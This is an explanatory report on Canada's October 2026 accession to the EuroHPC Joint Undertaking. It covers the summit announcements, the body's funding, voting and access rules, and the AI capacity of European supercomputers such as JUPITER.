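# Canada's entry into EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputer network

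## What Canada and the EU agreed in Montréal

On 30 October 2026, at a summit with the European Union in Montréal, Canada became the 39th participating state of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that pools European and national money to buy supercomputers and fund research on them. Participating states do not have to be EU members. Membership allows Canadian researchers and companies to apply for time on publicly funded machines in Germany, Italy, Finland and other European countries, at a time when demand for AI computing power is high.

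Before Canada joined, EuroHPC had 38 members: the 27 EU countries and 11 others, including Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Israel and Turkey. These figures come from a Politico report, which Slashdot's *Canada to Join EU Network of Supercomputers* (2026) quoted at length the day before the accession. Politico also reported a budget of €8.2 billion and a network of 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 AI Factories, which are centres that combine a supercomputer suited to AI with support for companies and researchers. McLauchlan's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026), written for the Canadian technology site BetaKit, gives the same three counts. The number of supercomputers is slightly uncertain. ServerNews' *К европейской суперкомпьютерной программе EuroHPC JU присоединилась Канада* (2026), a Russian-language summary of EuroHPC's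 announcement, lists 12 bought so far and separately mentions Alice Recoque, a machine under construction that EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) dates to 2027. Politico's count of 14 may include systems that are not yet in use.

### Some computing terms

Compute is processing capacity. In AI it mostly comes from GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers originally designed them to draw graphics, but they also suit neural networks, the type of program behind current AI systems. Running a neural network largely involves multiplying and adding big tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. A large AI computer connects thousands of GPUs with very fast links because the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results.

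A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). An exascale computer does at least 10^18 (a billion billion) FLOP/s at the high precision that scientific computing uses, which is 64 bits for each number. AI work can use much less precise numbers, of 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, which GPUs process many times faster. The same machine therefore has a far higher speed for AI than for climate simulation. A comparison between a European supercomputer and an American data centre is valid only if both speeds assume the same precision.

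AI needs compute for two quite different jobs. Training is the making of a model: the computer works through an enormous body of text or other data and keeps adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the model means using it afterwards, for instance to answer a question. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOPs for each parameter and each token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one), and running takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its training data come to 10 trillion tokens. Training then takes

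6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOPs.

A computer that kept up 10^18 FLOP/s without interruption would need 6 million seconds, or about 69 days, with no other users. A 1,000-token answer from the finished model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOPs, or a fifth of a millisecond on the same computer. A billion such answers would take more than two days.

Training an AI model is one huge job with an end date, while running a popular model involves many small jobs for as long as people use it. Public supercomputer centres generally hand out time in fixed allocations, which suit research and training much better than they suit a company with customers at all hours.

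### The texts of 30 October

EuroHPC JU's press release *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) describes the organisation Canada joined as a funding agency under EU law. Canada can now use the agency's supercomputing, AI and quantum resources alongside the other participating states, and Canadian scientists can work with European ones on research projects in those fields. The agency traces the relationship to a 1996 agreement on scientific and technological cooperation and to Canada's 2024 association with Horizon Europe. That programme, which funds EU research from 2021 to 2027, pays for part of EuroHPC.

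In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), the Canadian government promised "researchers, innovators and businesses" access to JUPITER, the exascale machine in Germany. McLauchlan reported that, according to the government, Canadians will be able to apply to use JUPITER, which is much less than having a reserved share of it. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI and digital innovation, told reporters in Montréal that membership meant "access to a compute power no one can build alone".

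The third text is the *Joint Statement* (2026) by the leaders of Canada and the European Union. Most of it concerns Ukraine, the Middle East, the Arctic, defence and trade. In the sixteenth paragraph, the leaders commit to working together on digital infrastructure, including the technologies that support AI, "from trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure to data, models, software". Later in the statement, they welcome Canada into EuroHPC and promise to cooperate more closely on advanced computing and AI infrastructure, as The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026) reported.

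"Sovereign" compute usually means compute that a country or bloc can use without depending on a foreign company or government, though definitions differ on how much of the supply chain must be domestic. A computer in Germany is foreign to Canada, so it counts as sovereign for Canadians only if one treats Canada and the EU as a single bloc for this purpose. The leaders were proposing something close to that when they wrote of creating a "common prosperity and economic security space".

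Canada and the EU made other digital commitments alongside this one, which Scott (2026) describes in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press. The two sides want to develop AI infrastructure, high-performance computing and cloud services, mainly for startups, smaller businesses and researchers. They also plan to work towards recognising each other's digital identities, cybersecurity arrangements and AI safety assessments. Recognising each other's safety assessments would presumably spare developers from having the same system evaluated twice, but this is only an aim so far, and there is no procedure for it.

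### The Alliance for the Future and "associate membership"

EuroHPC was one item on a long list. The summit, the 21st between Canada and the EU, ran over 29 and 30 October and brought together Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and António Costa, president of the European Council. On the first day Canada announced a public stake in Cohere, an AI company in Toronto. On the second the leaders launched the "Alliance for the Future", which Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026) broke down into six areas:

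- trade, and closer alignment of the rules that govern it
- research, digital technology and communications
- energy and critical raw materials
- finance
- security, including readiness for crises
- ties between people, such as student exchanges

Carney's office counted more than twenty new measures across them. It also described the alliance as open to a "variable geometry" of like-minded nations, a term from EU politics for arrangements in which different groups of countries join different projects. EuroHPC already works this way, as it includes Switzerland and Israel, which are not in the EU.

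More strikingly, Canada is to become the EU's first "associate member". Von der Leyen had proposed this six weeks earlier, on 16 September, in a speech to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. She argued that democracies faced a "fracture in the international rules-based system" and that Brussels and Ottawa needed to draw closer, according to *EU chief pitches 'associate member' status for Canada* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by Digital Journal. The day before the leaders met, Smith (2026) described the status as "without precedent or definition" in *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces*, written for the Canadian business site The Logic, and reported that the proposal had surprised officials on both sides of the Atlantic.

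Canada and the EU have not yet defined the "ever-closer association", short of full membership, that their leaders set out in the joint statement. The leaders agreed to define it by the 2027 summit, and Carney said that they would settle the substance, scale and scope over the coming months. Before the Montréal summit, EU officials had described to reporters a form of membership in which Canada and the EU would shape policy together on climate, energy, AI, innovation and security, and Canada would take a fuller part in EU programmes. Their model was Canada's participation in SAFE, a €150 billion EU fund for buying arms. Von der Leyen was no more precise in her post after the signing, which ENIKOS's *ΕΕ και Καναδάς αλλάζουν τον γεωπολιτικό χάρτη* (2026) reproduced. She listed closer policymaking, participation in EU programmes and "inter-institutional work", and said that the two sides were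 at the start of a journey.

Some coverage overstated the agreement. ENIKOS told Greek readers in the introduction to its article that the agreement makes Canada the first associate member, but the article itself correctly said that the leaders had laid the foundations for that. The confusion matters little for computing, since EuroHPC membership does not depend on the new status. Norway and the United Kingdom are participating states without being associate members, and Canada has its seat in EuroHPC whatever the 2027 summit decides.

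### Firm measures and proposals

According to Scott, only three of the technology announcements were past the proposal stage on the day they were made: the negotiations on digital trade, a separate pact between the competition authorities, and Canada's place in EuroHPC.

Of the three agreements, only Canada's EuroHPC membership took effect on 30 October. Negotiations on the other two have concluded. The Digital Trade Agreement, which has yet to enter into force, would set common rules for areas such as data flows and electronic contracts. The competition agreement would help the two sides' authorities act against companies that operate on both sides of the Atlantic.

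| Measure | Position on 30 October 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC membership | In force | EuroHPC JU |
| Digital Trade Agreement | Negotiations over, not in force | Scott |
| Competition Agreement | Negotiations over | Prime Minister of Canada |
| Canada in the next Horizon Europe | Negotiations still to open | Prime Minister of Canada |
| Link between instant payment systems | Negotiations in the coming months | Prime Minister of Canada |
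| New transatlantic data cable | First steps | McLauchlan |
| Joint AI infrastructure | Proposal | Scott |
| Associate membership | Definition due by the 2027 summit | Xinhua |

Scott's list leaves out Destination Earth, the European Commission's project to build a detailed digital model of the planet for predicting extreme weather. McLauchlan says Canada will contribute to it, but that too is yet to happen, so the omission doesn't change the general picture. Scott also says that extending closer ties of this kind to countries such as Brazil, Japan and South Korea could require tens of billions of dollars of investment in critical infrastructure, as well as shared technical standards that legislatures may find hard to adopt.

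Officials had long been working towards Canada's entry into EuroHPC, which makes its speed less surprising. The Logic had earlier reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, hoped Canada would be the first "offshore" country to join. *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records a meeting at which Virkkunen and Solomon signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI and the two sides agreed to work further on AI Factories and supercomputers.

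### What each side gave as its reason, and what the headlines made of it

The Canadian government justified the agreements in terms of sovereignty, which it defined unusually broadly. The Prime Minister's release opens with the claim that feeding, fuelling and defending a country is no longer enough, and that sovereignty now also requires secure access to things such as critical minerals, semiconductors, payment systems and AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada, European Union close Montreal summit with 'alliance for the future' pact* (2026) quoted Carney's shorter version, "greater affordability and deeper sovereignty". However, the release lists EuroHPC under a different heading, among measures to create opportunities for students, researchers and entrepreneurs, next to easier online sales to Europe. The benefit it gives for the supercomputers is faster discovery.

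EuroHPC tied Canada's entry to the EU's mission of "achieving strategic autonomy in HPC [high-performance computing], AI and quantum computing". Strategic autonomy is the EU's term for being able to act without relying on outside powers for essentials. That is a slightly odd reason to admit an outside power, unless the EU wants autonomy from another power in particular. Virkkunen had earlier given a more practical reason, according to The Logic: connecting the partners' digital infrastructure would give researchers and startups more of the compute they need to train and run advanced models.

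Several news outlets presented Canada's accession as a way to depend less on the United States or compete with it. WinFuture's headline, *Kanada geht auf Abstand zu den USA* (2026), said that Canada was distancing itself from the United States. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) added in its headline that the alliance "doesn't depend on Washington". Euronews' *EU and Canada to seal new alliance in Montréal under Trump's shadow* (2026) described the whole summit in similar terms. On the French site Clubic, Loupia's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (1 November 2026) presented the accession as a way for Europe to gain weight in AI against the United States, though its standfirst conceded that Europe and Canada together still do not catch up with the giant American computing centres.

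Euronews and WinFuture published on 30 October, several hours before the Canadian government issued its release, so their framing cannot have come from its wording. Scott, who had the documents, also concluded that Brussels and Ottawa want to reduce their dependence on infrastructure from the largest American technology companies. That is a reasonable inference from phrases such as "strategic autonomy" and "reducing shared vulnerabilities", but it is still an inference about motive. Whether EuroHPC membership could reduce that dependence is a separate question.

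In the first six paragraphs of the joint statement, the leaders justify the alliance by citing geopolitical tensions, economic fragmentation and competition for strategic technologies, and they name no third country. In the seventh, they reaffirm their support for the International Criminal Court and "deeply regret" the announcement of sanctions on it "by the United States". Scott also wrote that neither side made explicit reference to the United States, which is true of their argument for the alliance but not of the whole statement.

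## How EuroHPC is run and how Canada joined it

EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a body the EU can set up by law to run a research or technology programme with national governments and industry. It can own computers, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The EU founded it in 2018, with its seat in Luxembourg. Its present rules are in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which replaced the original law in 2021. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the EU's governments pass legislation, has since amended the regulation twice.

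EuroHPC's members are the EU (represented by the European Commission), the participating states and a few industry associations. In 2021 the Council listed the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland as members outright. It also listed Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey, on condition that they were associated with at least one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC. Any other country has to apply. The European Commission's overview page, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, lists associations for supercomputing technology, for data and AI, and for the quantum industry. These associations contribute resources and advice but have no vote.

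### The amendments of 2024 and 2026

The Council first amended the regulation on 17 June 2024, allowing EuroHPC to buy, upgrade and run AI Factories. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 41/2025* (2025) gives the amendment's official title, which refers to "a EuroHPC initiative for start-ups".

The Commission asked for a larger change on 15 July 2025. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) said that the best AI Factories would have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, enough only for "middle-range AI models". The Commission expected the next generation of leading models to need at least three to four times as many, or 75,000 to 100,000 processors in one facility. The existing rules did not provide for facilities on that scale, which the EU calls AI Gigafactories. The Commission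 also wanted to give EuroHPC a wider role in quantum technology. It did no impact assessment because it considered the amendment narrow.

All the governments voted in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), the notice that closed the vote on 16 January 2026. The final law, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), took effect on 20 January. It adds AI Gigafactories and quantum technologies to EuroHPC's fields of activity and raises the budget.

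It also changes the purpose of the ordinary supercomputers. In 2021 the Council wrote that their use "shall focus on civilian applications". The 2026 version drops those words, and the Commission explained in its proposal that the aim was to allow security applications as well. The new mission statement commits EuroHPC to rely "as far as possible on a European supply chain", which fits slightly awkwardly with its admission of Canada nine months later.

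### Where the money comes from

The EU pays for EuroHPC through Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme (which finances digital infrastructure and skills) and the Connecting Europe Facility (which finances cross-border networks). In January 2026 the Council of the EU raised the ceiling on the three programmes' combined contribution by about a third.

| EU programme | Main use in EuroHPC under the 2021 rules | Ceiling set in 2021 | Ceiling set in 2026 |
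|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | Research projects | €900 million | €1,660 million |
| Digital Europe Programme | Buying and running computers, skills | €1,981 million | €2,142 million |
| Connecting Europe Facility | Links between computers | €200 million | €320 million |
| Total | | €3,081 million | €4,122 million |

The participating states together must at least match the EU's contribution. Twice €4.12 billion is €8.24 billion, which is presumably where Politico's figure of €8.2 billion comes from. The Commission's overview page still has an older figure of about €7 billion, which is twice the 2021 ceiling on the EU's contribution, plus €900 million that the private members must contribute.

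Neither figure represents cash held centrally in Luxembourg. At least half of the €8.2 billion consists of national contributions, some of them in kind, such as when a host country covers the cost of running a machine. Spread over the seven years from 2021 to 2027, the total is roughly €1.2 billion a year.

The participating states divide the national half among themselves, without a formula from the Council, and each decides its own contribution. A country's payments therefore depend mainly on which machines and projects it chooses to support.

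### Who pays for a machine, and who gets its time

EuroHPC alone owns its exascale computers. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying them and up to half the cost of running them. The host country pays the rest, or shares it with other participating states in a "hosting consortium". The same split applies to quantum computers.

For mid-range machines, which are at most about ten times slower than exascale ones, the EU's share is no more than 35%, and EuroHPC co-owns the computer with the country or countries that pay the rest. For machines built mainly for industry, the EU pays up to 35% of the purchase price and a group of companies covers all other costs.

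The EU and the host's side each get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU pays 40% of the cost of an exascale machine, it gets 40% of the time on it, and the host's side gets 60%. The limits on EU funding therefore also limit the EU's share of the time.

Some invented but plausible numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that an exascale computer has 20,000 GPUs and costs €300 million to buy and €200 million to run over its life. If the EU pays the maximum, its contribution is

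0.5 × €300 million + 0.5 × €200 million = €250 million,

which is half of the total cost of €500 million. Running without a break, the machine supplies

20,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 175.2 million GPU hours a year.

The EU and the host's side each get 87.6 million of them. If the 35% ceiling for mid-range machines applied, the EU would get 61.3 million and the host's side 113.9 million.

If another participating state joined the hosting consortium and took over €50 million of the host's €250 million, it would pay a tenth of the total cost. The consortium's members decide among themselves how to divide their computing time, but the Council of the EU intended each member's share to reflect its contribution. The new member could then expect about 17.5 million GPU hours a year, and it would not have to compete for them with researchers from 38 other countries.

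Canadians who apply to EuroHPC compete for the EU's share of computing time. This time is free for public-sector users, companies working on research funded by Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, and, where appropriate, smaller companies developing their own innovations. Other commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the EU's time on each machine, or 17.5 million GPU hours a year in the example.

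No country has a quota in the EU's share. The Governing Board, EuroHPC's decision-making body, monitors how much of that share each participating state uses and can adjust the allocation between types of user. The EU can demand direct access to a machine for emergencies, or for cases it considers essential to its security and defence.

Canada cannot host a EuroHPC supercomputer because the regulation requires them all to be in EU countries. This complicates an idea that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, raised at the summit, when he told McLauchlan that Canada would be open to making its planned public AI supercomputer part of the European network. The new seal that lets EuroHPC connect national machines to its own is only for EU countries. However, an older clause lets EuroHPC support connections to computers that participating states make available voluntarily, and Canada now qualifies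 as a participating state.

### How the Governing Board votes

The Commission and the participating states each have one representative on the Governing Board. The representatives try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. The EU holds half of the votes and has to cast them as a block, so nothing passes against the Commission's wishes. How the other half is divided depends on the subject.

| Subject | Who votes alongside the Commission | Canada's position |
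|---|---|---|
| Admitting members, appointing the director, access rules for the EU's time on supercomputers | All participating states equally | One of 39 equal votes |
| Which supercomputers to buy and where to put them | EU countries | No vote |
| Tenders for a particular supercomputer, and its later sale or transfer | States that pay for it, in proportion | A vote only if it pays |
| Research, skills, networks and international cooperation | All participating states, then EU countries alone | A vote in the first round |
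| Plans and site selection for AI Gigafactories | EU countries | No vote |

On decisions where all the states have equal votes, Canada has one thirty-ninth of their combined 50%, or about 1.3% of the total. It has no vote on the choice of new supercomputers, the decision that most affects how much AI computing Europe has.

Decisions on research have to pass two rounds of voting. In the first, a proposal needs support from the Commission and at least 55% of the participating states, or 22 of the 39. The 27 EU countries can supply those votes alone, while the 12 non-EU members could block a proposal only if six EU countries joined them. Only EU countries vote in the second round, where a proposal needs at least 55% of them, representing at least 65% of their combined population.

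Non-EU members might be in an even weaker position. The Council of the EU wrote that they should vote on activities that receive money from the programmes with which they are associated. For a country associated only with Horizon Europe, that suggests research but not skills or networks. However, this wording is in a recital, an explanatory passage that comes before the binding articles of an EU law. The binding article gives all participating states the first-round vote without this restriction. The difference would matter only in a close vote, which may never happen because the Board aims for consensus.

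### What a country outside the EU has to do

A non-EU country must be associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme before it can apply to join EuroHPC. It then has to accept EuroHPC's statutes in writing, give its reasons for joining and explain how its national strategy for supercomputing or quantum technology fits EuroHPC's aims. The reference to quantum technology was added in January 2026. The Governing Board considers what the candidate would contribute and can ask for clarifications. Admission requires the votes of the Commission and at least half of the participating states, so only the Commission can block it alone.

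The regulation requires members to contribute but sets no entry fee. Members contribute mainly by helping to fund a machine or by supporting their own researchers in EuroHPC projects. For example, if a Canadian university's part in a project costs €1 million and EuroHPC reimburses 40% of that, the rules anticipate that Canada will add at least the same amount. The university would then have to find at most €200,000. However, since January the EU has had to pay the full cost of some early-stage quantum research.

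Each state can veto the use of its own money for its own applicants. A state that defaults on its commitments loses its vote until it pays, and the Board can revoke its membership.

Membership gives access to only some kinds of funding. According to another recital, organisations from a non-EU member should be eligible only for activities under a programme with which their country is associated. When EuroHPC JU announced Canada's accession, the only programme it mentioned was Horizon Europe. On that basis, Canadian organisations can seek grants for EuroHPC's research projects, but not from the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility.

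When EuroHPC buys a supercomputer or quantum computer, the Board may also restrict which suppliers can bid, for security reasons or to protect the EU's strategic autonomy. A Canadian manufacturer could therefore be excluded from a tender even though Canada's government sits on the Board. The Council of the EU wrote stricter rules for AI Gigafactories, but membership helps there because the limits on who may join a consortium apply mainly to companies from countries outside EuroHPC. The company that leads the consortium must still have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or companies there.

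#### What membership adds to association

Under the 2021 regulation, users in EU countries and in countries associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe have the right to use the EU's time on machines bought after 2020, whether or not their country is a member of EuroHPC. Read literally, the regulation gave Canadians a claim to time on JUPITER, the German exascale machine, from the moment Canada became associated with Horizon Europe in 2024. The official announcements, however, presented access to Europe's computers as a result of joining EuroHPC.

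This reading is uncertain because Canada's association covers only part of Horizon Europe, and the Council did not say whether a partial association is enough. The Board also sets the detailed access conditions and may have required more. But if the reading is right, the legal gains from accession are the votes described above and the chance to buy a guaranteed share of a machine through a hosting consortium. As an associated country outside EuroHPC, Canada could have sent a non-voting observer to the Board.

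The rules are less favourable to Canada for the oldest machines. The 2021 regulation reserved the EU's time on supercomputers from EuroHPC's first phase, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, for users in EU countries and in countries associated with Horizon 2020, the research programme that preceded Horizon Europe. Canada was never associated with Horizon 2020, so its users would need the Board to admit them, which it can do for any country in justified cases. In its announcement, EuroHPC promised Canada access alongside the other participating states, without distinguishing between older and newer machines.

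Albania did not have this problem when it joined as the 36th participating state, after a Governing Board meeting in Luxembourg in June 2025. It had taken part in EU research programmes since 2008 and had been associated with Horizon 2020, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *Albania Joins the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*.

The United Kingdom is closer to Canada's case because it is also a large economy outside the EU with a substantial computing programme of its own. It left the EU in 2020, became associated with Horizon Europe in 2024 and joined EuroHPC well before Canada. The same voting rules apply to all three countries. Canada's distance from Europe makes no legal difference, because the test is association with an EU programme.

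### Canada's route to membership

The 1996 agreement on scientific and technological cooperation, which came 22 years before EuroHPC existed, only started the relationship. Canada's association with Horizon Europe in July 2024 made membership possible, even though it covers only Pillar II, which funds joint research on subjects such as health, climate, energy and digital technology. The association excludes Pillar I's grants for individual scientists and Pillar III's support for innovative companies.

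Virkkunen's hope of making Canada the first "offshore" member became public in December 2025, when G7 ministers met in Montréal. She also told The Logic that the EU did not want to depend on any one country for critical technologies and was building up its own capacity, "but we also see that we can't be competitive alone" (Osman and Hemmadi, *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies*, 2025).

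Canada was looking for partners too. During the two-day meeting it signed agreements on AI and quantum technology with the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, argued that Canada and Europe each lacked the scale to compete internationally alone. To put even their combined scale in perspective, Osman and Hemmadi noted that OpenAI, Meta and other American companies were ordering AI infrastructure worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

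The EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council, a regular meeting on digital policy between the Commission and the Canadian government, met for the first time over the same days. Besides the memorandum on AI, the two sides signed one on digital credentials.

EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, dates the signing to 7 December, while Agence Europe's *Canada and European Union step up digital cooperation* (2025) gives Tuesday 9 December. The later date is more plausible because the 7th was a Sunday and The Logic, writing on the Tuesday, described the agreements as signed "this week".

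Canada joined less than eleven months after that meeting. Early in that period, in January 2026, the EU amended the law governing EuroHPC but left the route for non-EU applicants almost unchanged. Canada needed no special legislation or new category of membership. It used the same procedure as Albania, although its accession was announced at a summit.

### The terms of Canada's membership

Neither Canada nor EuroHPC appears to have published what Canada will pay. The regulation has no fee scale, so nobody can calculate the amount from the size of Canada's economy or population. Canada's payments to the EU for its association with Horizon Europe are separate. Neither side has announced a Canadian commitment to a particular machine, which would give Canada a guaranteed share of the machine's time and a vote on its tenders and eventual disposal.

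Canada's ordinary voting rights follow from the regulation and need no separate agreement. It is harder to establish which calls exclude Canadians. The announcements of 30 October named none, but such restrictions would be set out in EuroHPC's annual work programme and in individual calls. The Board revises that programme often. EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, the agency's register of publications, includes a ninth amendment to the 2026 programme and budget, dated 17 November. It also includes the Board's decision, posted the same day, to seek bids for a supercomputer for industry. Canadian companies would have to check each such tender for restrictions.

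Canada's membership lasts as long as EuroHPC, which exists until 31 December 2033, unless Canada withdraws. A member that wants to leave earlier must give six months' notice and remains bound by commitments that EuroHPC made before it leaves. EuroHPC must launch its last calls for proposals and tenders by the end of 2027, or by the end of 2028 in justified cases. Under the present law, it would spend the following years running its computers and finishing its projects, without starting new ones. To continue beyond that, it needs a new budget and probably a new regulation.

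Canada's membership can therefore outlast the EU budget period that ends in 2027, but Canadians' access to the machines is less secure. The rule on who may use the EU's computing time refers to countries associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, and Horizon Europe ends in 2027. The Council of the EU added a reference to "any subsequent relevant Union funding programme" in its 2026 provisions on AI Gigafactory consortia, but the 2021 rule on the use of supercomputers has no such wording.

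Canada and the EU have said they will negotiate Canada's association with the next Horizon Europe, due to begin in 2028, but they have not started talks. If the talks failed, it is unclear whether Canada would lose its seat. Later entrants such as Canada must be associated to apply, but the regulation has no clause on what happens if the association lapses. By contrast, Switzerland and the three other countries that the Council named conditionally in 2021 must be associated to be members.

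## The computers and what they can do for AI

Canada has joined a network of eleven working supercomputers. They vary greatly in size, and JUPITER alone supplies about half of the network's measured speed. EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026) counts twelve machines because it includes Alice Recoque, which EuroHPC has bought but which isn't due in France until 2027.

Those measurements come from the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that appears every June and November. It gives most speeds in petaFLOP/s. One petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, a thousandth of the exascale threshold.

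| System | Location | Main AI chips | Measured speed at 64 bits (petaFLOP/s) | TOP500 rank, November 2026 | Peak speed at 16 bits (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 1,000 | 5 | 23,300 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | about 11,900 AMD MI250X | 380 | 11 | 4,600 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 241 | 13 | 4,300 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 175 | 18 | 4,400 |
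| DAEDALUS | Attica, Greece | about 2,000 Nvidia GH200 | 86 | 33 or lower | 2,000 |
| Arrhenius | Linköping, Sweden | about 1,600 Nvidia GH200 | 67 | 44 or lower | 1,600 |

EuroHPC JU reported JUPITER's November rank, but the other ranks are inferences from the June list, in which LUMI was 11th, Leonardo 12th and MareNostrum 5 16th. The fastest newcomer in November was HANGANG, a South Korean machine that entered in 12th place, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The number of systems above 100 petaFLOP/s rose from 25 to 27, according to the same article. The second addition was presumably Lux, an American machine that entered in 14th place, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). HANGANG would push Leonardo down to 13th, and the two machines together would push MareNostrum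 5 down to 18th.

The chip counts for DAEDALUS and Arrhenius are also estimates, assuming each of their chips is as fast as one of JUPITER's. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's peak speed for one chip.

The other five machines are MeluXina in Luxembourg, Karolina in Czechia, Discoverer in Bulgaria, Deucalion in Portugal and Vega in Slovenia. They are much smaller and matter little for training large models. Together the six systems in the table reach nearly 2 exaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision, about a tenth of the total for all 500 machines on the list.

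Leonardo has also gained an extension, LISA, which entered the TOP500 in November. It has 1,328 GPUs in 166 servers and cost €50 million, including operating costs. EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026) describes it as the network's first computing partition "designed from the ground up specifically for AI workloads". Dell and the Italian firm E4 are supplying another AI machine to the same Italian AI Factory.

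### JUPITER

JUPITER began operating in September 2025 at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. It has two modules (EuroHPC JU, *Our Supercomputers*). The Cluster Module is for general scientific programs and uses Rhea1, a processor from the French company SiPearl. The Booster Module contains the GPUs and does the AI work. The TOP500 result is for the Booster alone.

Each of the Booster's chips is a GH200, which Nvidia calls a "superchip" because it joins an ordinary processor to a GPU in one package. EuroHPC puts their number at approximately 24,000. The TOP500's core count allows a more exact figure. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), an article in the Russian computing press, gives 4,801,344 cores for JUPITER. A GH200 has 72 processor cores and 132 GPU units that the TOP500 also counts as cores, or 204 in all, and

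4,801,344 ÷ 204 = 23,536 chips.

The chips sit in groups of four, and each group has four network links of 200 gigabits per second. In training, each chip works on its own portion of the data, and the chips must then combine their results before adjusting the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of adjustments at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. A single link carries 25 gigabytes per second, so sending one set would take eight seconds, and training involves many thousands of such rounds. Engineers therefore divide the model among many chips and send results while the next calculation is running.

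Storage is much less of a constraint. JUPITER has 20 petabytes of fast flash storage, and the text for 10 trillion tokens takes up roughly 40 terabytes, or about 0.2% of that.

JUPITER performs 63.3 billion operations per second per watt, according to heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer*. At 10^18 operations per second, it would use about 16 megawatts, or 11 gigawatt-hours over a month. It is the most efficient exascale machine on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers of all sizes by efficiency, though it was only 16th overall in November. It runs on renewable electricity, EUbusiness reported, and its designers planned to use its waste heat to warm buildings on the campus.

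JUPITER's budget is about €500 million, which covers the purchase and about six years of operation. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay the rest. Computing time is shared in proportion to funding, so the EU gets half of JUPITER's.

EuroHPC lists the training of language models among JUPITER's applications, along with climate simulation, materials research and digital models of the heart and brain. The list describes intended uses and includes no finished AI model. The better-documented examples of AI training in the network come from LUMI and MareNostrum 5, which have been running longer.

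### Alice Recoque

The second exascale machine will be in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and is named after a French computer pioneer. EuroHPC and a hosting consortium of France, the Netherlands and Greece are sharing its total cost of about €550 million.

Its GPUs will come from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. BeBeez's *El Capitan retains Top500 crown* (2025) described the machine as the third exascale system with AMD chips, after two in the United States. AMD has announced that the GPU model, the MI430X, will have 432 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 gigabytes for the GPU in each of JUPITER's superchips. Extra memory helps with AI because developers can divide a large model among fewer chips, which then exchange less data.

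Alice Recoque would roughly double the network's exascale capacity, but its contribution to AI will depend on its speed at lower precision.

### Why a TOP500 rank is a poor guide to AI capacity

The TOP500 ranks machines by a single test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which the computer solves one very large set of linear equations. With n equations, this takes about (2/3) × n³ operations. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, give n as 37.6 million for LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place. That comes to 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which take LineShine about four and a half hours at its speed of 2.2 × 10^18 per second.

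The HPL benchmark requires 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Climate scientists need that accuracy because small errors can build up in a long simulation of the atmosphere. Developers commonly train neural networks with a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three digits. A GH200 chip has a peak speed of about 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 64 bits and 990 × 10^12 at 16 bits, which is nearly 15 times as fast.

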